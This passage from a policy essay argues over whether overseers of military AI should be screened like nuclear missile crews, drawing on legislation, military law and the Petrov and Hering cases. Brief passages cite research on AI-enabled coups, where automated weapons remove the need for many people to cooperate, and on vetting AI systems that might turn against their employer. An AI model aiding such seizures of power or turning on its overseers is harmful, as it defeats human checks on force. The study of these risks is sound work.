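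Britain has published much less than the United States about crew reliability, and apparently nothing as detailed as the American manual. It does have a security clearance, called Developed Vetting, for people with regular access to its most sensitive secrets. This involves a deep background check with a long personal interview and a review of their finances. Crew reliability matters at least as much in Britain, because its submarine crews can fire their missiles without a code from shore. The main safeguards against an unauthorised launch are the crew's procedures and the need for several people to act together.

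Russia has not published screening criteria or removal procedures that could be compared with the American ones. Some of what is known comes from a programme to secure former Soviet weapons, under which the United States supplied polygraphs and drug and alcohol testing equipment in the 1990s and 2000s to the Russian directorate that looks after nuclear warheads. A deserter who had served at a nuclear base told the BBC in 2024 that staff there faced constant checks and lie-detector tests. This is only one account, but it is consistent with the supply of that equipment.

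China's screening is the hardest to describe. Foreign analysts who study Chinese military publications report that missile troops undergo political vetting and psychological testing. The Communist Party also places political officers throughout the armed forces. Loyalty to the Party is a condition of service, so a publicly stated objection to nuclear duty would probably count as a political failing. No public Chinese manual confirms this or explains how a unit removes someone from nuclear work.

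## The case for screening AI overseers like nuclear crews

In the United States, a crane operator who moves nuclear warheads has to go through reliability screening. Under the published rules, someone who supervises a hundred armed drones needs a training course and perhaps a security clearance. The case for screening AI overseers like nuclear crews starts from this mismatch.

No government, think tank or scholar appears to have published a plan to screen AI overseers like nuclear crews. People have proposed related measures, mostly to keep humans in control of military AI in general. Extending those measures to a reliability programme for overseers is an inference, but a fairly strong argument supports it.

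### One person, many weapons

An overseer of military AI who is drunk, bribed or intent on murder could do far more harm than a soldier with a rifle in the same state, who can shoot the people near him until someone stops him. For example, an overseer might supervise a hundred drones that search for and attack vehicles inside an area he draws on a map. If he draws the area around a convoy of refugees, whether because of malice, blackmail or a hangover, the drones may attack before any colleague notices.

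The harm can also build up slowly. Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day and five of them are wrong. An alert officer catches four of the five, while one who has been drinking heavily catches only one. After 30 days, the alert officer has approved 30 wrong targets and the drinker has approved 120, although no single day looked alarming.

Commanders also need to know that overseers will carry out a valid order. An infantry company that crosses a bridge expecting a drone swarm to cover it will suffer if the swarm's supervisor decides at that moment that he can't go through with it. Nuclear planners take this kind of failure seriously. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, treats a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons as a risk that deserves attention alongside accidental or unauthorised use.

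An objection does much less harm if it comes to light early. If someone objects at an interview, the service spends a few weeks finding a replacement. If they object in combat, people who were relying on the weapon may die and the objector may face a court martial, so a supporter of screening would argue that asking early is also kinder to the objector. A court remarked in the Tilley case that a missile silo allows no wavering, and a supporter would say the same of an air-defence console with a missile twenty seconds away.

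The PRP has spread beyond nuclear weapons. An older Army regulation aligned the Army's nuclear programme with a similar one for chemical weapons. This is a useful precedent, although people who guard or handle chemical weapons have more in common with the crane operator than with someone who judges targets.

### What people have proposed so far

Two bills that came before the U.S. Senate in June 2026 would make the Pentagon name the people responsible for its AI. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require "a clearly identified accountable human decision-maker", or a chain of them, for each high-consequence use. These decision-makers would need enough training to understand how the system fails, and the practical ability to pause or override it. The Pentagon would normally have to identify them and the operators to Congress 15 days before first deploying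 a new category of system.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. It would also protect staff who report concerns about AI. Both bills address what overseers must know and be able to do, but their provisions on human responsibility don't include a check on whether an overseer is sober, solvent, loyal or willing.

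Other proposals focus less on the individual overseer. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress for "a statutory floor on human involvement in lethal engagement decisions". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo on nuclear command systems, recommends testing AI with operators who are "tired, distracted, or under pressure". These tests would assess whether the system is safe when such operators use it, not whether a particular operator should keep the job. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, does ask for particular people, but for their skill rather than their reliability. Its 2025 statement to Congress, reproduced in part in Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), calls for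 data scientists with expertise in AI.

There are proposals to vet the people who build advanced AI, and even the AI itself, but apparently none to vet the officer who decides whether to act on its output. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies examine their employees' finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, substance use and social media behaviour, and design internal systems that resemble clearances. These checks are similar to the PRP's, but they are meant to protect AI laboratories against spies and other insiders. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) considers how to vet AI systems as if they were new employees who might turn against their employer.

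Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that AI could help run the PRP by sifting the information from continuing evaluation and flagging items for a human to review. He does not propose extending the PRP to people who oversee AI.

### Carrying the nuclear rules over

A screening programme for AI overseers would need to sort posts into tiers, as the PRP does. The list in Gillibrand's bill could serve as a start. It classes AI as high-consequence if it supports lethal targeting, nuclear launch or cyber operations outside the Pentagon's own networks. It also covers autonomous weapons and some domestic analysis of individuals. But the list has no tiers, so it puts a ship's defensive gun in the same class as software for choosing nuclear targets.

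Officials could grade posts within that class by how much harm the holder could do before anyone else could step in, and by whether the holder could hide it. This is roughly how the PRP separates critical posts from controlled ones. Commanders review their list of nuclear posts once a year, but a software update could change the possible harm from an AI post overnight, so officials should review the post's grade after each major update.

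A named official would certify each overseer. The designated commander in Schiff's bill would be a poor choice, because the bill defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That may be a general who has never met the operator. A squadron commander or the head of a targeting cell would know the operator better. Targeting cells also use contractors and people on loan from other units, and the Department of Defense's nuclear programme already has rules for both. The programme covers contractors through their contracts, and it requires the new certifying official to interview any certified person who transfers to another nuclear post.

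The nuclear programme also screens the certifying official to the standard required for the most sensitive post in the unit. That rule is worth copying, since a colonel who presses for faster approvals may be more dangerous than the captain who gives them.

Continuing evaluation could work better for AI overseers than for missile crews, who can demonstrate their performance only in drills. An officer who reviews targets makes real decisions every day, and the software can record each one. A commander could see how long she spends on a target, how often she disagrees with the software and whether she was right. He could also add false targets to her simulator sessions and count how many she catches. Schiff's bill would require records of operators' actions, although their purpose would be to review engagements afterward.

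The same bill would limit the use of AI to monitor overseers by banning the Pentagon from using it to infer anyone's emotional state, religion or political identity. Lin's software could still flag an arrest or an unpaid debt, but it could not use an overseer's voice to judge whether he was close to a breakdown.

Two-person approval would need different rules for different posts. When a human is in the loop, the rules could require two officers to approve each strike. If each officer misses one wrong target in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. In practice they look at the same screen and may trust the same software, so the gain would be smaller. The pair would also wrongly reject more valid targets. If each officer rejects one valid target in twenty, the pair will reject almost one in ten.

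Requiring two people to agree before stopping a weapon with a human on the loop would be dangerous. A better rule would require two people to launch a swarm or widen its hunting area, but let either one halt it. This rule is harder to apply to defensive weapons, because one disloyal sailor could switch off a ship's gun and leave the ship exposed. For those weapons, the rule might let one person hold fire for a few seconds but require two people to shut the gun down.

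The last feature to transfer is removal on doubt. An older U.S. Air Force instruction for nuclear units directed "the removal of all individuals with questionable reliability". Under the same rule, a commander with serious doubts about an AI overseer would suspend them first and investigate afterwards, without having to prove wrongdoing. Supporters accept that some good overseers will lose their posts this way, because they think a damaged career is a smaller harm than a massacre, particularly if removal is not a punishment.

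Screening rules like those for nuclear crews would treat most stated moral objections as a reason to doubt an overseer's reliability. If an officer says he will not carry out a lawful use of the weapon, his commander cannot count on him to follow that kind of order. But a careful version of the rule would spare an officer who only wants assurance that an order is lawful. Missile crews have to check that a launch order is genuine before they act on it, and nobody considers them unreliable for doing so.

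### Three posts sorted into tiers

The grading would put the supervisor of the hundred armed drones in the top tier. He is on the loop, so the drones keep attacking if he is asleep, and he can redirect all of them at once, which may be too fast for a colleague to correct him. His tier should depend on what he can do, so the supervisor of a hundred unarmed survey drones would need much lighter checks or none. Gillibrand's bill would ban this armed swarm, because it allows autonomous weapons only for a few purposes, such as defending a base or a ship against incoming attacks. Without such a ban, his post comes closest to justifying nuclear standards.

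The officer who approves targets one at a time belongs in the lower tier. She is in the loop, so nobody fires unless she acts. Each decision covers one target, and intelligence staff, lawyers and the crew that delivers the weapon may all have a chance to catch her mistakes. The earlier arithmetic about the drinking officer is an argument for the top tier, because small errors add up. But a commander who checks a sample of her decisions every week could find the pattern well before the end of the month. She should move to the top tier if she approves targets in batches, or if nobody reviews a target after her.

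The maintainer of an AI early-warning tool also belongs in the top tier, even though she never touches a weapon, because she has access to the software and understands it well enough to change its output without anyone noticing. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches for attacks on North America. A bad update to a tool like this could hide a real attack or show a false one.

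Loyal staff can cause a false alarm by mistake, as happened in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live American nuclear command computer. Lin argues that an AI judging the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains exactly the data that an attack would produce. People further along the chain might still spot the error, as they did in 1979, but they would have less reason to doubt a system that is usually right.

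The PRP probably covers some of these maintainers already, but the number of such tools is uncertain. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, whereas Mishra and Reiner list several uses of AI in those systems, including rule-based warning software. The two sources probably mean different things by AI.

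Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, also says the boundary is hard to draw. Image-recognition software and language models with no formal link to nuclear weapons can still shape the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers. If everyone who maintained such a tool needed certification, the top tier would include much of the intelligence staff. A workable limit would be to include only maintainers who could change a tool's output without an independent check.

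The maintainer's case also shows that people in the top tier need not all be asked the same questions. It matters whether the swarm supervisor is willing to attack, but the maintainer, like the Energy Department's warhead engineers, never has to fire anything. Requiring a positive attitude towards the weapons for her job would exclude some competent people without improving safety.

### Where the analogy weakens

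Nuclear crews are few. The Air Force's screening programme covered 12,000 people in 2012, and screening each of them took a little over three hours of work that year. No public count of AI overseers exists, but they may soon include a corporal in any infantry platoon. At the Air Force's rate, screening 100,000 people would take about 320,000 hours a year, the full-time work of roughly 170 staff. That seems affordable for an organisation as large as the Pentagon, although the Air Force figure covers only work at bases and probably leaves out most of the cost of background investigations.

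Empty posts are likely to be a bigger problem. If a unit has ten swarm supervisors and suspends two, the other eight must each work a quarter more hours or leave some shifts uncovered. Tired people make worse overseers, so strict screening could cause some of the mistakes it is meant to prevent. In a long war a unit may lose supervisors every week and be unable to wait for medical records. The Department of Defense lets the services set up procedures for timely screening of people they need for wartime missions, but faster checks will probably miss more.

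The two jobs also differ in pace. A missile officer may finish her tour without receiving a real launch order, while an AI overseer may face hundreds of cases in a shift. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a human could still be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

Overseeing AI changes which failures are most likely. The PRP was built to find people who are unstable, addicted, dishonest or disloyal. McDonnell and colleagues name four human problems with AI in nuclear operations: misplaced trust in the system, unskilled use, loss of skill and shorter time for decisions. A stable, sober and loyal officer could face all four. Drug tests and credit checks will not detect automation bias, which, according to ARI, is strongest in the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as when communications fail.

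AI overseers make a different kind of decision from missile crews, and this difference is the hardest to get around. A missile crew that refused one genuine order in twenty would be a disaster, but an officer who rejects one proposed target in twenty may be doing exactly what her commander wants, if those targets are wrong. Willingness to act is therefore a good measure of a missile officer but only a partial measure of an overseer. Even for nuclear weapons, Lin thinks that people without real fear of nuclear war are probably not the best ones to decide on their use. He means the people who make the decision, not the crews who carry it out, and many AI overseers resemble the decision-makers.

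Screening also carries a stigma. If seeing a therapist can lead to suspension, some overseers will avoid therapy, and their commanders will know less about them than before. Drone units have tried to make it easier for crews to talk about what they have seen, and a duty to report every such conversation could undo that work. Even if removal is officially not a punishment, colleagues will wonder why someone was removed.

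### Covering only the top tier

Supporters of screening can answer most of these objections by arguing that only the highest tier needs nuclear-style checks. The PRP already works this way. The Department of Defense limits certified posts to the minimum number the mission requires, and leaves out even some armed backup forces that help protect nuclear weapons. An AI programme could require only training for an infantry corporal with one small drone, and reserve the full checks for supervisors of large armed swarms, maintainers who can alter critical software undetected, and officers who give final approval to whole batches of targets.

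Cost is no longer a serious objection when so few people are covered. Staffing is also easier, provided the services certify some spare supervisors in advance, and far fewer people have to worry about what they tell a doctor. The top tier will grow if American forces move from approving attacks to monitoring them, as the Pentagon's targeting doctrine expects, because each supervisor will then control more weapons. That added control also makes screening them more important.

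The reply is weaker on tempo and the kind of decision. A swarm supervisor in the top tier still has to judge cases quickly and notice when the machine is wrong. The nuclear checks on drink, debt, coercion and tampering suit this post well, but the demand for a positive attitude suits it badly. The programme would also need simulator tests of judgment, which the PRP has never had.

Limiting the programme to the top tier would also leave out most of the officers who approve individual targets. Public accounts do not establish whether such an officer let through the strike on the school in Minab. If one did, one of the worst known errors of the Iran war came from a post the narrower programme would not cover.

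## The case that readiness to refuse is part of the job

Willingness to act is a better measure of a missile officer than of someone who reviews targets proposed by software. Critics of nuclear-style screening can therefore argue that an overseer has to be ready to refuse, and that treating this readiness as a warning sign would remove the people the job needs.

### The purpose of an overseer

Armed forces put a person over the system to stop wrongful actions, and the argument begins with that purpose. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who expected the human at the end of the chain to make the last assessment of *proportionality*, or whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable given what the attack would achieve. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the phrase "human in the loop" guarantees very little, because it sets no minimum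 for what the human has to do.

An officer who would approve every target prevents no mistakes. Suppose again that software proposes 100 targets a day and five of them are wrong. If she approves all 100, the same five wrong targets are struck as if the software had run unsupervised. She adds only a short delay and a person to blame. A supervisor on the loop who would never press the stop button is equally useless.

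A screen that favours willingness to proceed may therefore exclude people for the readiness to refuse that the post requires. If a commander interviews ten candidates and turns away the three who hesitated, he may have lost the three who would have caught the most targeting errors. Later candidates will hear about it and keep their doubts to themselves.

This last step is the weakest, because a person can be willing to carry out every lawful strike and still refuse the unlawful ones. *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) describes a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military were the most likely to agree with obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not with obeying orders to take part in war crimes. The survey is old and measured opinions rather than conduct, but it counts against assuming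 that an officer with a positive attitude would approve anything. The argument works well against a screen that penalises every hesitation, but less well against one that covers only lawful uses of the weapon.

### The law on orders and the law on targets

American military law presumes that an order concerning a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one does so at his own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier tried for obeying an order can plead that he was following orders, but the plea fails if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The International Committee of the Red Cross states a similar rule for all armed forces (quoted in ABC News, 2025).

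Lawyers often call this a duty to refuse. Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, points out that American law enforces it only indirectly. Obeying an unlawful order is not itself an offence, but a soldier who shoots prisoners on command can be prosecuted for the killing. Maurer wants Congress to define exactly what an unlawful order is, which no American military code or manual does, and to make obeying one a form of dereliction of duty.

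Maurer gives an example close to an overseer's work. A drone operator receives an order to fire on a boat whose crew allegedly carries drugs to the United States. The order comes through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and violates none of the operator's own rights. The operator could not tell from the official description of an order from a superior officer that this one was unlawful, although Maurer reports that most expert commentators consider such strikes illegal. If the operator refuses, a military judge may decide months later whether he was right.

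The oath also differs by rank. Officers and enlisted troops both swear to support the Constitution, but enlisted troops also swear to obey the president and their officers, in accordance with regulations and military law. Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general whom Maurer quotes, infers from this that officers are supposed to act as "constitutional circuit breakers". On his view, a captain in a targeting cell has a clearer professional duty to question an order than a corporal with a drone, though neither may carry out a plainly criminal order.

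Much of an overseer's work falls outside the law on orders, because a machine's proposal isn't an order. An officer who rejects a building the software picked as a target isn't disobeying anyone. That law would matter only if her commander told her to approve the target anyway.

The law on targets applies to her every day. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must not go ahead if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but accepts broadly similar duties.

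These duties closely match the job of approving targets. An officer who stops checking because the software is usually right may breach them. What counts as "feasible" depends heavily on the time available, since she can check much less in two minutes than in two hours. A commander who sets the pace therefore shares responsibility for what she misses.

### Where legal and moral refusal run together

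A soldier who refuses an order on legal grounds claims that nobody may carry it out, while one who refuses on moral grounds claims that he himself will not, whatever the law permits. American courts treat the two differently. In *United States v. Wilson*, a military court held that conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying a lawful command, quoting the Supreme Court's 1879 warning that to decide otherwise would let every citizen become "a law unto himself".

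Legal and moral judgment are harder to separate at the console. No formula determines whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, so an officer applying the legal test must make a partly moral judgment. Moral reactions also help people recognise illegal orders. Mark Osiel, a law professor whom Maurer cites, lists an act's moral gravity among the factors that make it obviously illegal. An officer who felt nothing on reading an order to fire on a hospital might be slower to see that it was a crime.

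In its doctrine, the US Army tells soldiers to disobey an "unlawful or immoral order". But a court-martial would not accept immorality alone as a defence, so a soldier who followed the doctrine by refusing a lawful but immoral order could go to prison.

A targeting officer who says she will not approve strikes on men in their family homes is ruling out some strikes she could also refuse on legal grounds, such as one that would kill a dozen relatives to reach a low-ranking fighter. She is also ruling out strikes that may be lawful, such as one on a senior commander whose family has left the house, where she would have only her conscience to cite.

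### The dispute over the November 2025 video

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the military or the intelligence agencies, posted a video telling American troops and intelligence staff that they could refuse illegal orders. They were Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. They did not name a specific order. At the time, critics and some allied governments were questioning the legality of American strikes on suspected drug boats, and courts were hearing challenges to President Trump's deployment of the National Guard in American cities.

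Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". He later told Fox News that he was not threatening the lawmakers with death but thought they were in serious trouble, according to ČT24's Czech report *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům*. A White House spokeswoman told ABC News (2026) that the lawmakers had encouraged troops to defy lawful orders. Kelly maintained that he had restated the military code.

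Prosecutors sought to charge the six, reportedly under a law against interfering with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces. On 10 February 2026, a grand jury refused to indict them. SAN's *Pirro abandons bid to indict six Democrats after grand jury rejection* cites reports that the prosecutors then closed the investigation.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, separately censured Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings that could have lowered his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment while the case continued, finding that it was retaliation for protected speech (Cole, 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*, CNN).

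The government appealed. At the hearing on 7 May, its lawyer argued that Hegseth had inferred from a pattern of public statements that Kelly meant to counsel disobedience. The lawyer agreed that Kelly had never used the words "disobey lawful orders", according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. Cole (2026), in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*, reported that two of the three judges seemed ready to reject the appeal and the third was more sympathetic to the government. The injunction was still in force in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), and no ruling on the appeal appears to have become public by late November.

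The courts are deciding what a retired officer may say, and their decision will not settle when a serving soldier may refuse an order. The dispute is over what people mean when they talk about refusing illegal orders before anyone has given one. The government did not ask the courts to hold that troops must obey such orders. A commander faces the same uncertainty when a candidate says in an interview that she would refuse an unlawful strike. He could take this as the rule she learned in training or as advance notice of disobedience. Leon's ruling would not help her much, because it depended on Kelly being retired, and courts let the services restrict the speech of serving members much more than that of retired ones.

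### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Supporters of readiness to refuse often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to assess the warning and report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

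In later interviews, Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for reporting the 1983 missile warning as a false alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he afterwards put the odds that the warning was real at about even. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

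At most, Petrov departed from a procedure that required him to pass on what the computer showed. He did not refuse a launch order, because nobody had given one, and he had no means of launching anything himself. If he had reported the warning as a real attack, more senior officers would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have found the error, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war.

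The episode is good evidence that a person who doubts a machine can stop a dangerous mistake from going further, but poor evidence about conscience. As far as anyone knows, Petrov had voiced no objection to Soviet nuclear weapons, and he might well have passed a test for a positive attitude. He questioned the data rather than the people in command, unlike Harold Hering, the American missile trainee who asked how he could know that the president was sane. A committed opponent of nuclear weapons in Petrov's position might have reported a false alarm whatever the screen showed, which would have been correct that night but wrong during a real attack.

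Petrov thought character mattered. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed any of them would have raised the alarm. This fits the argument that people used to obeying orders make poor overseers, but it is one man's opinion, given thirty years later, about colleagues who never faced the same decision.

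### Refusal as a check on the misuse of force

Petrov dealt with a mistake, but a wrongful action can also be deliberate. A president who wants to fire on a peaceful crowd or arrest the opposition needs other people to do it, and they can refuse. Ghiotto (2025), writing in a New York University law journal, considers a hypothetical president who orders Navy commandos to kill a political rival. The military should disobey, but Ghiotto argues that service members lack the tools to tell whether such an order is lawful, particularly when the president supplies a legal justification that makes it look lawful.

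Automation could weaken this check by reducing the number of people who have to agree. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued this in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research group. People who seize power have historically needed many others to cooperate, and machines that replace soldiers would remove part of that need.

Suppose that one soldier in ten would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd. In a company of 100, about ten would refuse, and the rest would see them refuse while deciding what to do. If one person supervises 100 armed drones instead, there is a nine-in-ten chance that all the drones fire and a one-in-ten chance that none do. The average number of weapons withheld is the same, but refusal can no longer spread from one soldier to the next, and there are fewer witnesses. The leader can also replace one supervisor more easily than a company.

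A leader who plans to misuse force would struggle to find 100 soldiers who would all obey him, but he may need only one supervisor for a drone swarm, and he can pick that person. Under the nuclear rules, a commander must remove anyone whose reliability he has lost confidence in. The same rule in a drone command would let a dishonest commander remove the people most likely to stop him and describe each removal as routine. Because one swarm supervisor controls so many weapons, the post is the best candidate for strict screening, but it is also the most dangerous place for a screen that rewards compliance.

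The few people who remain may be less inclined to question what they see. Maurer, relying on his own experience because he knows of no study, thinks soldiers are least likely to question an order that comes from a much higher rank, looks routine and comes from someone they trust. An AI-proposed strike could meet all three. It arrives through a system that generals have approved, it resembles the previous fifty, and the overseer may assume that lawyers have checked it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that commanders may defer to faulty AI advice. It also describes a system that picks a target from bad sensor data and leaves the operator no time to override it, so the operator's readiness to refuse makes no difference.

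The misuse argument is hard to weigh because leaders who expect refusal may never give the order, and there is little record of orders that were never given. The danger is smaller with an army that mostly fights abroad under close legal supervision than with one that a president can use against his own cities.

### Civilian control and lawful orders

In a democracy, elected civilians decide whether and whom to fight. If every overseer could block attacks they disliked, unelected officers would take over part of that decision. A supervisor who thought a war unwise could hold back 100 weapons without persuading any voters. AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* (2025), citing a CNN report, notes that legal experts distinguish a patently illegal order from a policy an officer merely disagrees with.

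In *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, Braver (2026) proposes a slightly wider exception. He spent six months observing a military college and interviewed people who write Army doctrine. He found an influential view that officers, who swear an oath to the Constitution rather than the president, should reject any order that is "illegal, unethical or immoral". Braver thinks this view allows too much refusal. He argues that officers should disobey an order only if it is "illegal or manifestly unethical", and that they should report the refusal to their superiors immediately and risk punishment.

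Under Braver's rule, the superior learns of a veto and can explain the order, withdraw it, or give the task to someone else, and a court can later judge who was right. This works well for an officer who approves targets over hours, but poorly for an air-defence supervisor with a missile twenty seconds away, because nobody can overrule him in time. Civilian control is therefore a better reason for strict screening in fast posts than in slow ones. It does not justify worrying about an officer who rejects a target because the imagery is three years old, since she is applying the rules that the civilians approved.

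Many stated moral objections amount to refusing lawful orders, and supporters have more trouble defending these. The argument from the purpose of oversight justifies stopping wrongful actions, but not blocking a lawful strike, which is a wrongful veto if troops are depending on the strike. A supporter can reply that few people refuse lightly. Fidell, Fissell and Cave (2025) warn in *Sourcebook*, a guide to the law on military orders, that disobedience can bring significant penalties and damage a career.

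The legality of many orders is also unclear. 6abc's *Can military members refuse orders?* notes that a military lawyer has probably judged an order by the time it reaches the troops, which is a reason to trust it. That reason is weaker when software generates targets by the hundred. Lawyers may have reviewed the system, or the list as a whole, without looking at each building, so an overseer who balks at one entry could be the first person to examine it.

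Another objection is that stated principles may not predict conduct. Someone who sounds firm in an interview may give way when a superior insists, as the well-known obedience experiments suggest, while a colleague who never mentioned his principles may refuse. Supporters can answer that if statements predict so little, a commander has no good reason to exclude people for making them. That reply is fair, but it also leaves supporters no good reason to prefer objectors, so they can defend tolerating objectors but not recruiting them.

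### Selecting for case-by-case judgment

One solution is to select people who decide each case on its facts, rather than selecting for obedience or objection. An obedient officer has decided before she sees the target, and so has an officer who objects to a whole class of strikes. The service would want someone who approves valid targets, rejects the others and can explain the difference. Braver's rule describes how such an officer should behave, but no armed force appears to have published a test for finding one.

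A test could have the candidate review fifty targets in a simulator. Most are valid, a few rest on outdated imagery, and one is plainly a working hospital. Halfway through, an instructor playing her superior tells her to hurry up and approve the rest. Assessors record how many valid targets she approved, how many bad ones she rejected, and whether she reported her refusals openly. She fails if she approves everything or rejects everything. In an interview, the assessors could also ask what would make her refuse. They would be worried if she said "nothing" and reassured if she listed the facts she would check.

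The sergeant who objects to all war would fail this test. The drone crew member who rejects weapons that select their own targets could not supervise such a weapon, but might do well at approving targets one by one. The officer who asks how old the data are would probably score best. For the officer who refuses strikes on family homes, the result would depend on whether she was willing to examine each strike. If she did, and found most of them disproportionate, she would be exercising judgment. If she refused without looking, she would be as predictable as the officer who approves everything, and no more useful on a difficult case.

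The assessors would know the right answers only because they had planted them. Competent officers disagree about many real cases, and "manifestly unethical" is vague enough to divide them further. A commander who disliked vetoes could mark down every refusal as poor judgment, which would in effect bring back the screen for willingness. The service could limit this by fixing the answers in advance and using assessors from outside the unit. Making the pressure realistic would be harder. A candidate knows that the instructor is acting and that refusing him will probably earn her marks, whereas an angry colonel on a real operation could end her career.

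## The case for moving objectors to other work without penalty

An officer who expects a stated doubt to end her career has a good reason to keep it to herself. That is why some people want to move objectors to other work without penalty. They accept that a commander may take someone off a post because of a moral objection, but think that person should keep the same rank, pay, clearance and prospects. Like supporters of strict screening, they want commanders to be able to rely on whoever sits at the console. But a commander often learns of a doubt only if the person who has it tells him.

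Suppose 100 officers train to supervise armed drones, and ten of them privately doubt that they could let the drones attack. If the military dismisses officers who admit such doubts, perhaps two of the ten speak up and eight take up their posts. If it transfers them on equal terms, perhaps seven speak up and three take up their posts. The harsher rule would then put more doubters in charge of drones. These numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that fear of punishment keeps people quiet and that hidden doubts affect what people do on duty.

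Aviation gives the first assumption some support. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who do. Pilots and other aviation staff have sent in well over a million reports. The comparison is limited, though, because admitting a missed altitude is easier than admitting a doubt about one's whole job.

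Better evidence comes from the US Air Force's missile crews. By the 1960s the Air Force had promised that disqualification from nuclear duty would not be a punishment. In March 1970 an instructor told a class of missile trainees that anyone with personal qualms should speak up immediately. Lieutenant John VanderMolen, a former intelligence officer, said he objected to using nuclear weapons to destroy population centres, and a colonel assured him that leaving the course would not jeopardise his career. The Air Force cancelled his promotion to captain that spring and discharged him in February 1971.

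In *John H. Vandermolen, Appellant, v. John C. Stetson*, Judge Bazelon (1977) ordered the Air Force to take VanderMolen back, mainly because the board that removed him from the course had given him no lawyer and kept no transcript. Bazelon also held that cancelling a promotion because of the disqualification was a punishment that the rules forbade. He noted the instructors' "evident good intentions", but the instructors did not control what happened to VanderMolen after he left the school. An instructor's assurance gives little protection if other officers decide on promotions and discharges.

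### Harold Hering's question

Harold Hering flew helicopters under fire in the Vietnam War to rescue men who had been shot down. By 1973 he was a major, and the Air Force was moving pilots his age to desk jobs. He chose to train as a missile launch officer instead, to stay close to the front line.

A few weeks into the course, Hering noticed that his instructors described elaborate checks on the launch crews but none on the president. After class he asked what would stop a president who was making a crazy decision, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. Hering read parts of his letter for Radiolab's radio documentary *Nukes* (2017). The letter said that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to put blind faith in one man's judgment.

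The Air Force took Hering off the course about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders, and said he had no need to know the answer. By his account, an official at one hearing offered to tear up the question and forget about it, but Hering still wanted a reply. He then asked for a different assignment. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, took away his Top Secret clearance, and permanently disqualified him from its reliability programme. It also stopped him flying, which cost him his flight pay. He appealed for two years and had to retire in 1975.

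General Russell Dougherty, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, gave a different account. He wrote that Hering had repeatedly said he would turn the key, but had added a condition each time, such as believing the order was legal or being convinced that a launch was morally necessary. When Radiolab read this to Hering, he denied ever saying it. The documentary's makers had not seen the Air Force's file on the case, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

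The Air Force had a reason to keep Hering out of a launch centre if Dougherty was right, but could have let him serve there if, as Hering held, he had asked only for assurance. Neither account gives a reason for a rescue pilot with an outstanding record to lose his promotion or stop flying. On the no-penalty view, the Air Force was free to decide whether he served on a launch crew, but should have granted the transfer he asked for.

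Hering's question had no reassuring answer. William Perry, a former defence secretary, told Radiolab that nobody has the right to countermand a president's order to launch. An officer's question about the age of a target's imagery is easier to deal with. His commander can find out and tell him, and then doesn't need to move him to other work.

### Larry Tilley's discharge

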